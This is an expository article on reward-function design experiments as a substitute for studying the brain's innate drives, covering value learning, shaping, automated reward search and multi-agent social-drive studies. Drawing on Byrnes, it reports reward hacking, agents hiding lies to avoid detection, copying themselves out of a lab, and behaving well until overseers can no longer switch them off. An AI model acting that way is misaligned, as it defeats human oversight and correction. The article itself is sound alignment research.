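# Reward-design experiments in AI as a substitute for neuroscience of innate drives

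## What is an innate drive, and why might an AI need one?

An innate drive is a motivation that an animal has from birth, such as hunger or the aversion to pain. AI researchers are interested in such drives because many AI systems learn through reinforcement learning, which resembles how animals learn from pleasure and pain. A program tries things, receives a number called reward for what happens, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought higher numbers. A programmer writes the rule that sets the reward, whereas an animal's rule is a product of evolution.

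Researchers in AI alignment, who try to build AI systems with the motives their designers intended, want to know which rule would produce an AI that cares about people. Humans care about one another at least some of the time, so one way to find out is to study the brain circuits behind compassion or parental care. The other way is to write candidate rules, train artificial agents on them and see how the agents behave. Experiments on living brains are slow and hard to do on people, which raises the question of whether experiments on artificial agents could be used instead.

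### Reward and value in a small agent

Suppose a simulated mouse is in a corridor of four squares, with food in the last. The programmer gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the food and 0 for every other step. This rule is the reward function, the part of a learning agent that scores what happens and so determines what the agent learns to seek or avoid. It fits on one line of code and doesn't specify how to reach the food.

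For that the mouse keeps a table with one number per square, its estimate of the reward still to come from there. The table is its value function. All the numbers start at zero. Each time the mouse moves from a square s to the next square s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects the number for the square it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · ( r + γ · V(s′) − V(s) )

The part in parentheses is the prediction error, the gap between what the mouse expected at s and what it now has reason to expect. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the mouse closes at once, and the discount γ makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, and the mouse walking from left to right on every run, the numbers develop like this:

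| Square | After run 1 | After run 2 | After run 3 | After many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The estimates spread backwards from the food. When a trained mouse in square 2 is free to choose, it compares the estimates for the neighbouring squares, 1.00 on the right and 0.81 on the left, and goes right.

Suppose the programmer now replaces the food with an electric shock that has a reward of −1. The mouse still goes right, because it chooses using its value function, which still reflects the old corridor. The estimate for square 3 drops from 1 to 0 only after the shock, and the mouse turns back the next time it reaches square 2. More elaborate agents use their value functions to compare whole plans before carrying any out, but they too receive the reward only after acting.

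At the start, the table is all zeros, so a mouse that chose its own way would have no reason to walk to the end of the corridor rather than back and forth at the beginning. Programmers often deal with this through intrinsic motivation, which is reward that an agent generates for itself beyond the reward for its task. Here, a small bonus for entering a square that the mouse has rarely visited would be enough.

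In a reward-design experiment, a researcher studies such changes by training agents under different reward functions, ideally with the same learning algorithm, and comparing the resulting behaviour. The agent learns in an inner loop, while a person or an automatic search chooses the next reward function to try in an outer loop.

### Drives in the brain

In real animals, some dopamine neurons have responses that closely parallel the prediction error in the mouse's formula, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone recounts in an essay for Asterisk. If brains do something like reinforcement learning, they need a reward function too. An innate drive would then be one term in the reward function an animal is born with, such as a penalty for pain or a reward for eating when hungry.

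Much of the current discussion of where that function sits goes back to Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety. In *Two subsystems*, a part of his online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region learns from scratch. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than nine tenths of the brain by volume, starts life with useless output and becomes useful through experience. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, and he holds that its mostly inborn circuits compute the brain's reward. In his view, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms but develop different skills because different signals train them. The squirrel gets reward for burying nuts in autumn and the person for gaining social status, though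 Byrnes admits that this is too simple.

A drive in this sense is much cruder than a goal. A goal such as getting out of debt comes from inborn rewards working on a learned picture of the world, and the steering subsystem has no concept of debt. It has no concept of a colleague or a friend either, so it is unclear how it could reward kindness to one. Byrnes's proposed answer involves two social drives he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

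In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his summary of the revised series, Byrnes says that most evolutionary psychologists would probably reject this division, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex itself. Chen and Macosko (2026), who make atlases of brain cells, support it in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. They report that the mouse brain has the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex repeats much the same types throughout. We would expect that pattern if the deep regions held many separate inborn rules, and Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as a biological reward function. The cell data are evidence for the idea, but their endorsement is not independent, since they credit Byrnes with inspiring it.

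### How a reward function can fail

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is earning reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Chen and Macosko retell a case in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect power-ups because this scored more than winning the race.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns a goal that fits the reward in training but not in new situations. The problem is then in the value function, which the agent uses to evaluate plans it has never tried.

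In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) finds the clearest examples of goal misgeneralization in people. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. The drug would bring plenty of reward, but they act on their value function, which rates the plan of taking it as bad. Some people in effect edit their own reward function, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

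This is sensible from the person's point of view. Byrnes wants the reader to take the point of view of a programmer who has written a reward function and finds that the agent avoids it or rewrites it. The programmer can then no longer tell from the code what the agent will try to do. The reward function may not correct the agent later, either. If the agent plans to copy itself out of the laboratory, a correction afterwards comes too late, like the shock at the end of the corridor.

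Byrnes also coined the term behaviourist reward, for reward that depends only on an agent's outward behaviour and its effects, not on what the agent is thinking. Reward for winning at chess is behaviourist, as are almost all the other rewards that reinforcement learning researchers use. He thinks such reward is unsuitable for a capable agent. A penalty for lying can only follow lies that are detected, so it also penalises getting caught, and he expects the agent to learn to avoid detection. Reward for novelty is not behaviourist, because novelty depends on what the agent already knows, and he believes that human social drives are not behaviourist either. His argument rests on reasoning about how such agents learn, and nobody has an agent capable enough to test it fully. If it holds, the usual candidates do not include a safe reward function for such an agent.

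### Brain-like AGI and today's language models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the things people do, such as inventing technologies and carrying out complex projects. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical version that would learn and form its motives using algorithms similar to the brain's. Byrnes expects it to be a form of model-based reinforcement learning that hasn't been invented yet. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of the world, uses it to imagine plans, and rates those plans with a value function. The source code of a brain-like AGI would have what Byrnes's summary calls a "reward function slot", where the builders could put whatever they liked.

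The designers' choice of reward function would matter a great deal, because a learning algorithm does not supply motives of its own. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. If its reward function always returned zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. Intelligence does not seem to produce kindness either. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who could carry out elaborate plans. Such people can answer questions about ethics correctly without feeling motivated to act on their answers. An AGI could likewise understand perfectly well what its designers wanted without being motivated to do it.

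Byrnes is therefore pessimistic about which drives developers will install. An AGI probably needs a few drives to become intelligent, especially curiosity, at least early in training, before it has learned that exploring is useful. Developers will therefore work out how to build those. They can reach AGI without the human social drives, which nobody currently knows how to code. Developers can easily write a drive that no animal has, such as reward for a rising bank balance. Byrnes expects such a drive to work well while the system is weak, but to fail catastrophically once the system is competent enough to think of hacking into the bank's website.

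The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which developers first train to predict enormous amounts of mostly human-written text and then train further by reinforcement learning. Chen and Macosko describe one common form of this further training, in which developers infer a reward model from people's judgements of which answers they prefer and use it to adjust a network that has already done most of its learning. This is nearly the reverse of the order in animals, whose drives are there from the beginning.

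Byrnes grants, in *The technical alignment problem*, that language models arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way. He attributes this to imitation, in which the models absorb human behaviour directly from text without having to find it rewarding. A brain-like AGI would not learn that way, so he thinks the good behaviour of language models is little evidence of how such an AGI would behave. He also argues that imitation keeps language models from working things out far beyond what humans already know. This second argument is weaker, because he made it in January 2026 and the models have advanced a long way since.

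Researchers disagree about whether brain-like AGI will be built. Byrnes guesses, with almost no confidence, that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away. According to Marblestone, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed a path to AGI that overlaps with Byrnes's picture. Many others think that large enough language models will be sufficient, and Marblestone concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for AI safety. A third possibility is that future language models will get most of their competence from reinforcement learning, and *Reward Function Design* extends the argument against behaviourist reward to that case. The choice of reward function would then matter a lot even if nobody built a brain-like system.

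### The question of substitution

Byrnes finds very little work on what the reward function of such an agent should be. Reinforcement learning researchers, he writes in his summary, have always been far more interested in how to maximize reward functions than in what they should be, and a 300-page textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on that question. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, with many thousands of papers on how reward changes the learned parts of the brain and hardly any on what the brain's reward function is. One reason is that experimenters who study learning need only something rats like and something they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. Why rats like cheese makes no difference to the experiment. Marblestone makes a similar complaint about AI researchers, who in his view have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but neglected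 the signals that training should use.

Byrnes ends his series with a list of research programmes and rates the priority of each out of five stars. Reverse-engineering human social instincts gets five. Reward function design, which he added in the 2026 revision, gets four, or five when the work aims specifically at alignment. These ratings suggest that he does not think only neuroscience can answer the question.

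How much each programme can contribute depends on what kind of AGI one hopes to build. Byrnes distinguishes between controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI. For a controlled AGI, the designers decide what it should want, such as to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and use the reward function and other tools to make it want that. For a social-instinct AGI, they install some edited version of the inborn drives behind human altruism. Because they do not specify the resulting motives, their confidence comes from understanding the process that forms them.

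Neuroscience can clearly help build a social-instinct AGI, and humans are proof that such drives can produce decent behaviour. There is no such natural proof for a controlled AGI. But the human precedent is limited, because an AGI would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, and its copy of the drives would almost certainly be incomplete. Its builders would need to know how drives and experience combine to form a moral outlook. Researchers can study this in artificial agents by changing the drives and the experience separately. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-inspired alignment, proposes testing designs for altruism in simulation.

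Marblestone puts more emphasis on studying the brain. He wants researchers to compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts, to borrow the brain's methods of teaching itself rather than copy the brain exactly. He acknowledges that this would require very large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and would probably take more than a few years to produce results. He also warns against overselling the idea, since even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

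A similar doubt applies to experiments on artificial agents. Researchers already train an agent, see what it does, change the reward function if they dislike the result and train again, which Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". Reward-design experiments use the same loop to answer a research question. Byrnes thinks the loop will keep working for a while, but he expects it to break down when agents plan well enough to foresee that their programmers might switch them off or edit them. An agent with the wrong goal could then behave well until its programmers could no longer do either.

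To replace the neuroscience, reward-design experiments would have to produce, without studying the brain, a reward function that makes an agent care about people. They would also have to provide some reason to think the agent would still care as it became more capable. Byrnes does not think the field is close. He thinks it still lacks the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts get their properties, and he hopes neuroscience will help supply that language.

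## How is an experiment on a reward function run?

A researcher comparing reward functions needs a score for the trained agents that does not depend on the reward they collect, because doubling every number in a reward function doubles the total reward without changing the best behaviour. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took such a score from biology. Animals pass on their inborn reward function if it leads them to have offspring, however much pleasure they get along the way. A designer can likewise choose a fitness measure, separate from the reward, and look for the reward function whose agents score highest on it.

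### The optimal reward problem

The designer begins with a learning agent A, a fitness measure F, a set R of candidate reward functions and a distribution P of environments in which the agent should do well. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), define the best reward function r* in this way:

r* = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[ F(h) ], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

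The designer picks a candidate reward function r, draws an environment M at random from P, and lets the agent live there for a whole lifetime while it learns from r. The agent's history h is the record of what it observed and did, and F turns h into one number. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over many such lifetimes, and arg max for the candidate with the highest average. The agent never receives F, which the designer uses only in the outer loop.

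R always includes the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent for exactly what F counts, so the best r can't do worse than that. It is less obvious how another reward could do better, since a designer who wants an animal to eat would naturally reward it for eating.

### A hungry and thirsty animal

Singh and colleagues ran an experiment on reward functions in a small simulated world. An animal lives on a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another. Their locations stay fixed throughout a lifetime of 75,000 steps but change from one lifetime to the next. At every step the animal can move one square, eat or drink.

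A meal ends the animal's hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each later step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. The animal cannot eat while it is thirsty. Its fitness is the number of steps it spends without hunger, so drinking does not raise fitness directly.

The reward could depend only on whether the animal was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers made up a complete reward function. The researchers tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1. The best one was this:

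| State of the animal | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The rewards in the first two rows differ by 0.04, although their fitness is the same. This difference is a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had such a penalty.

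It helps because an animal rewarded only for eating takes a long time to learn that drinking is worth anything. Most of its early drinks lead to no meal. In a grid of this size, food and water are between 5 and 16 steps apart. If the animal drinks and then walks straight to the food, its chance of arriving still free of thirst is 0.9⁵, or 59%, at the shortest distance and 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, at the longest. An untrained animal wanders, so its chance is lower.

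With the penalty, a hungry animal gains 0.04 per step as soon as it drinks. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, this relief is worth a total of 0.04 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.37, while the animal stays hungry, which is not far below the 0.5 for a step without hunger or thirst. The animal can learn the value of water from drinking itself, and it is then able to eat more often.

Fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04, and only penalties close to that value beat the reward functions that ignored thirst. Some other reward functions kept the animal free of thirst for much longer, but it then ate too little.

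The reward function also needed a small penalty for hunger. Giving a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because the animal's initial estimates were close to zero. If each hungry step carries a small penalty, the actions the animal has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores. Without the penalty, it has the same problem as the mouse in the corridor whose table was all zeros.

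Although the fitness measure counted only hunger, the experiment produced something like an innate drive to drink. The reward function encoded the fact that water is useful, which was true in every lifetime, and the value function learned where the water was. But Singh and colleagues could find this drive only because thirst was one of the two things they let the reward depend on. A search could likewise find a drive to care about people only if the set R contained one.

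### Limited agents

An animal with unlimited time would eventually learn on its own that water leads to food. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that, in general, the best reward differs from the designer's goal to make up for the agent's limitations.

One experiment used a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. When the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it needs to plan eight steps to foresee a meal. For each planning depth, the researchers searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing things the bird has not done recently.

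At a planning depth of zero, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At eight or more, rewarding only eating was already optimal. In between, the extra reward helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's goal.

The effect can be very large. In a version by Singh and colleagues, the bird could not see a worm until it was on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, it kept expecting food where it had found some before and got stuck, eating an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5, and one rewarded with the best mixture ate 408.7.

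This is a problem for using the method to find human-like drives. A search in small agents may find drives that only compensate for the agents' weaknesses and that a more capable agent would not need. If the conjecture is right, the best reward for a sufficiently capable agent is the fitness measure itself, which the designer still has to specify.

### Adding reward without changing the goal

Programmers often add reward to speed up learning, which is called shaping, but this can easily go wrong. In the corridor example, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for the food, and the discount is 0.9. Suppose the programmer also gives it 0.5 for every step to the right. From square 2, going straight to the food now brings 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. Going back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever brings 0.5 on every second step, for a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63, so the mouse does best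 if it never eats.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The programmer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives an extra

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 0, 0.5 and 1 for the first three squares, and 0 once the run is over. A step from square 2 to square 3 now adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the step back adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55. Starting from square 2, walking back and forth between these squares forever totals −0.5, and going straight to the food totals 0.4. Without the added reward, the totals were 0 and 0.9, so both have fallen by 0.5, the potential of the square where the mouse started.

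The same happens on any route. When one adds up the extra rewards with their discounts, the Φ(s′) of each step cancels against the −Φ(s) of the next:

Σ γᵗ · ( γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ) = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change where it started. Its policies (the rules by which it could choose its actions) therefore keep the same ranking, and the best one stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer knows certain things about how the environment works.

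The guarantee is of limited use to the agents discussed above. Singh and colleagues point out that the bird needed a permanent change in behaviour, which this kind of shaping cannot produce because its influence disappears as the agent learns. In robotics, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes have come from simpler added rewards without any guarantee. For alignment, shaping could help an agent learn faster to pursue a goal already in its reward function, but it could not add a missing concern for people.

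### From candidate to result

An experiment starts with the fitness measure, which the researcher should fix before seeing any results. In robotics, it may be forward speed or the share of attempts in which the robot opens a drawer. The researcher then chooses a set of candidate reward functions. Each candidate can be a table of numbers, as for the thirsty animal, a weighted sum of features, as for the bird, or any program that returns a number. A larger set can contain better reward functions but takes longer to search.

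The researcher then trains several agents under each candidate, because chance affects learning, sometimes strongly. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own method averaged 8.96 on a simulated robot hand and a rival averaged 7.97, but the rival's results had a standard deviation of 3.58. Picking the highest scorer from many candidates also introduces bias, because that candidate was probably also lucky. Chang and colleagues therefore retest their winning reward function with five new random seeds.

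A reward function may also suit only the environments used in the search. Sorg and colleagues checked for this with two worlds that were difficult for different reasons. One had a dark room where the bird could not tell where it was, and the other had a fan that blew it away from the worm. With a reward function optimized in the dark-room world, the bird ate 0.078 worms per step in the windy one. It ate 0.081 with the best reward function found in the windy world itself, and 0.034 when rewarded only for eating. They call this a small and preliminary illustration. The bird and its way of learning were the same in both worlds.

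Finally, someone has to watch what the agents do, because an agent can score well while behaving badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, gives good examples. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Of 67 trained humanoid robots, nine got at least three quarters of the available score for walking or crawling, and human raters found the movements of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked on the spot. Both earned comparable scores, so the measure was at fault and not only the learning.

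Some faults in a reward function can be found before any training. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* proposes eight simple checks, and its survey of published work on self-driving cars found flaws in nearly all the reward functions it examined.

### Experts at work

Most people still search for reward functions by hand. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes how Sony's team trained a program to race in the video game Gran Turismo. When the team rewarded only progress around the track, the program learned to follow a fast opponent without risking a collision, so the team added a reward for passing. For Dota 2, OpenAI had experts on the game set the weights of many reward signals. A version rewarded only according to whether it won or lost learned about ten times more slowly.

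Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), examined how well this works. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They ran their experiments on a version of the hungry and thirsty animal that lived for 200 steps, and used the same fitness measure.

They first ran an experiment without human designers, training ten agents under each of 5,196 reward functions with the same kind of learning algorithm as Singh and colleagues. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm, either the discount or the learning rate, and repeated the training. If some reward functions were better regardless of the setting, the functions should have ranked similarly before and after the change. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

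One reward function gave −1 in three of the four states and 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty. Over a whole training run, agents with this reward function spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger when the discount was 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues compared 107 reward functions across four algorithms, and the correlation between algorithms was 0.25 for one of the six pairs and no higher than 0.13 for the rest.

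Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each reward function was tested with only ten agents and many of the candidates probably perform about equally well. But the researchers repeated the most extreme comparisons with up to 1,000 new agents each, and the differences remained.

Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, then had an hour to produce the best agent they could. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry would have been enough, but 97% of the participants added something to that reward.

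The best policy was the right one for 83% of the final reward functions when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. If the food is far away, an animal with this reward function gets the most reward by staying at the water and drinking forever.

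The researchers trace such errors to how the participants thought about reward. While 83% rated how good each state was, only 30% mentioned that reward adds up over time, which can make a mediocre state very attractive if the agent can stay in it.

Many participants also overfitted their reward functions, tuning them to the algorithm they were using. One tried a reward function that later scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, but dropped it for another that scored 1,031. By the researchers' criterion, 15 of 22 participants overfitted. That criterion is easy to meet, since one discarded reward function only had to clearly beat the final one on any of three algorithms, so the rank correlations are better evidence.

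If a drive makes agents helpful in one experiment, the result may hold only for that drive combined with the learning algorithm used. Researchers can address this by repeating the experiment with several algorithms. Copying the brain's reward function has the same problem. That function evolved together with the brain's own way of learning, so even a faithful copy might work poorly with a different one.

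### Automatic search

Singh and colleagues tried every candidate, which is possible only if the set of candidates is small. Later researchers treated reward functions as small programs and evolved them, changing and recombining the best in each generation. Others used gradients to calculate which direction to adjust the numbers in a reward function to raise fitness. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the evolutionary approach took many training runs, while the more structured methods needed a fixed form of reward function or access to the workings of the agent's learning algorithm.

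*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model, GPT-4, to make better guesses at reward functions. The researchers gave it a description of a task and the simulator's source code, and it wrote 16 reward functions as computer code. They trained an agent with each one and kept the reward function with the best fitness. They then gave GPT-4 a summary of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and it wrote 16 revised versions. They ran five such rounds per search and five searches per task.

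The resulting reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. If anything, the comparison favoured the humans, because the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit their reward functions.

Newer methods mostly change how the search uses earlier attempts. Eureka revises the best candidate from the previous round, even if an older one was better. Chang and colleagues keep the five best candidates so far and have the language model do three jobs: invent new reward functions, make the current best one more stable, and combine two good ones. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the attempts in a tree and explores the promising branches. REvolve evolves several separate populations of reward functions. Chang and colleagues compare the methods on six robot tasks, using a scale where the bare task signal scores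 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. They report averages of 1.46 for Eureka, 1.85 for REvolve, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 2.49 for their own method.

The differences between these methods may be less reliable than they look. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six methods under equal conditions on 21 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the reward functions. REvolve did best overall of the six, and the other five were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as showing the model the simulator's source code, and only four clearly helped. They then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second.

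They also measured how far the reward functions were from the ones supplied with the tasks. The distance did not generally shrink from round to round, and a smaller distance was not associated with better performance. Quite different reward functions can evidently lead to equally good behaviour, at least in robot control. This is encouraging for using experiments in place of neuroscience, because it suggests that researchers might find a reward function that works without finding the one in the human brain. It also means that they would learn little about the brain's reward function from success with an artificial agent.

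### No fitness measure for caring

All of this depends on F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka relies on a performance metric that somebody has already defined. Booth and colleagues say the same of their own study, and add that their method would not readily apply where such a metric is hard to specify. For walking, researchers can at least start with speed and revise the metric when the robot hops backwards, but there is no agreed measure of how much an agent cares about people.

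Writing out a motivation in full as code is probably hopeless. In the discussion under *Reward Function Design*, a commenter asks why anyone who could do that would still need a reward function, when they could put the motivation straight into the agent's planner.

A designer could ask people to judge the agents instead. Mathewson argues that all reward ultimately depends on human judgement, and one of the two winning methods above works without a given score by having an AI model rate the robot's success from images. But judges see only some of what matters. In the study by the Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers, two people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.54 for whether it had moved naturally. On the care-robot tasks, where success can depend on forces that a video does not show, people's ratings of completion had a correlation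 of only 0.36 with the official score. The raters were two of the researchers, so the figures are rough, but caring would surely be harder to judge than task completion or natural movement.

Better judges would not remove the difficulty, because F scores only the agent's history. An agent that cares about people could have the same history in a test as one that looks after them only to keep its programmers from switching it off. F would give both the same score, so the search would not favor the reward function that produced the caring agent. A researcher could have F score the agent's internal states as well, but would then have to know which ones amount to caring.

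## Which helpful drives have been found by experimenting with artificial agents?

Nobody has a fitness measure for caring, so researchers looking for helpful drives usually measure something they can count, often how much reward a group of agents earns when each member could do better by exploiting the others. Three experiments from 2018 tested social drives this way, using the same two games.

Both games put five agents on a grid and give an agent a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a nearby river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, and agents earn nothing for leaving the field to clean it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. At each step, an apple has a 5% chance of growing back in a spot with at least three apples close by, a 0.5% chance with one and no chance with none, so a stripped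 patch stays bare until the game ends. In both games, an agent can fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50.

Agents rewarded only for the apples they collect themselves do badly. In Cleanup they leave the cleaning to one another, and in Harvest they collect all the apples as fast as they can.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a drive from economics. Many people will give up money in laboratory games to avoid an unequal outcome, and the economists Fehr and Schmidt had described this with two penalties. Agent i, one of N agents, receives

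uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here r is what an agent has earned, and the sums run over all the other agents j. The α term penalises having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the β term penalises having more, which they compare to guilt. Agents seldom collect apples in the same step, so the version for these games compares running totals in which older apples gradually count for less.

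The best results came with α at 5 and the guilt weight, β, at 0.05. Even a guilt weight this small adds up, because the agent is penalized at every step while it is ahead. If the running total fades by 2.5% per step, being one apple ahead of everyone reduces the agent's reward by a total of 0.05 × (1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + …) = 0.05 × 40 = 2, twice the reward from the apple.

Envy works mainly through fines. Suppose one agent has earned 10 and the other four have earned 4 each. Ignoring the fading, an envious agent with 4 receives a reward of 4 − 5/4 × 6 = −3.5. If it fines the leader, it drops to 3 and the leader drops to −40. It is then behind only the other three, by 1 each, and receives 3 − 5/4 × 3 = −0.75. The fine increases the agent's reward even though the agent earns nothing from it.

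Guilt solved the cooperation problem in Cleanup, but envy did not help. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but one envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples because it fined agents that took too many.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward, its benefit disappeared. The drives evidently helped partly by giving agents an early signal of a distant consequence, much as the penalty for thirst did for the animal on the 6-by-6 grid.

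Envy and guilt both had serious drawbacks. The envious agents in Harvest destroyed a huge share of the group's earnings through fines. The guilty agents in Cleanup were easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

### A social drive found by search

Hughes and colleagues took the form of their drive from economics and tuned two numbers. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, left more of the work to simulated evolution. An agent's reward was its own apples plus the output of a tiny neural network:

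u = vᵀ σ( Wᵀ f + b )

The list f contains the amount each of the five players has earned recently. The network computes two weighted sums of these amounts, using the weights W and the offsets b, and σ replaces any negative sum with zero. The network then adds the two results, weighted by v. These weights and offsets, fourteen numbers in all, define the drive. Depending on their values, an agent may find the success of others rewarding or unpleasant, or be indifferent to it.

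At first each agent had its own network, and evolution favoured agents that collected many apples themselves. With randomly chosen partners, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a network, whose total reward fell to zero. In Harvest they did moderately better than agents without a network. Wang and colleagues say the networks tended to evolve selfishly, as evolutionary theory predicts.

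The researchers then gave all five players in a game the same reward network and let the networks evolve separately from the agents. Evolution still selected agents by their own earnings but selected reward networks by the whole group's earnings. These groups did about as well as those with hand-designed guilt and envy. Giving each player its own reward network also worked if the researchers put cooperative agents together in the same games, but this required an honest record of who had cooperated.

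In Cleanup, one of the two weights in v ended up close to zero. Wang and colleagues interpret the resulting drive as finding it rewarding when other agents are rewarded. This is fairly close to what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, and the researchers found it without using brain data. But they had made it possible by letting an agent's reward depend on what others earned, and likely by selecting for the group's total reward.

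The network that evolved for Harvest was different, with two large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there also had to keep others from taking too much. A drive that evolved in one of these games might therefore do poorly in the other. The researchers also tried a network that used what the other agents expected to earn, taken from their value functions, instead of what they had earned. This network was less stable and usually did worse, probably because the agents first had to learn good estimates.

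### Reward for influence

In both experiments, agents could see exactly how much the others were earning. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a social drive that did not need this. They rewarded an agent k for affecting what others do:

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) gives the probabilities of agent j's possible actions, given what j sees and what k has just done. The second distribution averages over everything k might have done. D_KL measures how much the two distributions differ. If j turns left half the time on average, but 90% of the time after what k has done, k receives a reward of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j ignores k, the two distributions are the same and k receives no reward.

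There were three versions. The first calculated influence directly from the other agents' policies. In the second, the agents could send each other symbols, and the reward was for influence through these messages. In the third, each agent learned to predict what the others would do and estimated its influence from the predictions. Jaques and colleagues compare the total earnings of the groups:

| Drive | Cleanup | Harvest |
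|---|---|---|
| None, own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Guilt or envy (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, from the others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, from learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

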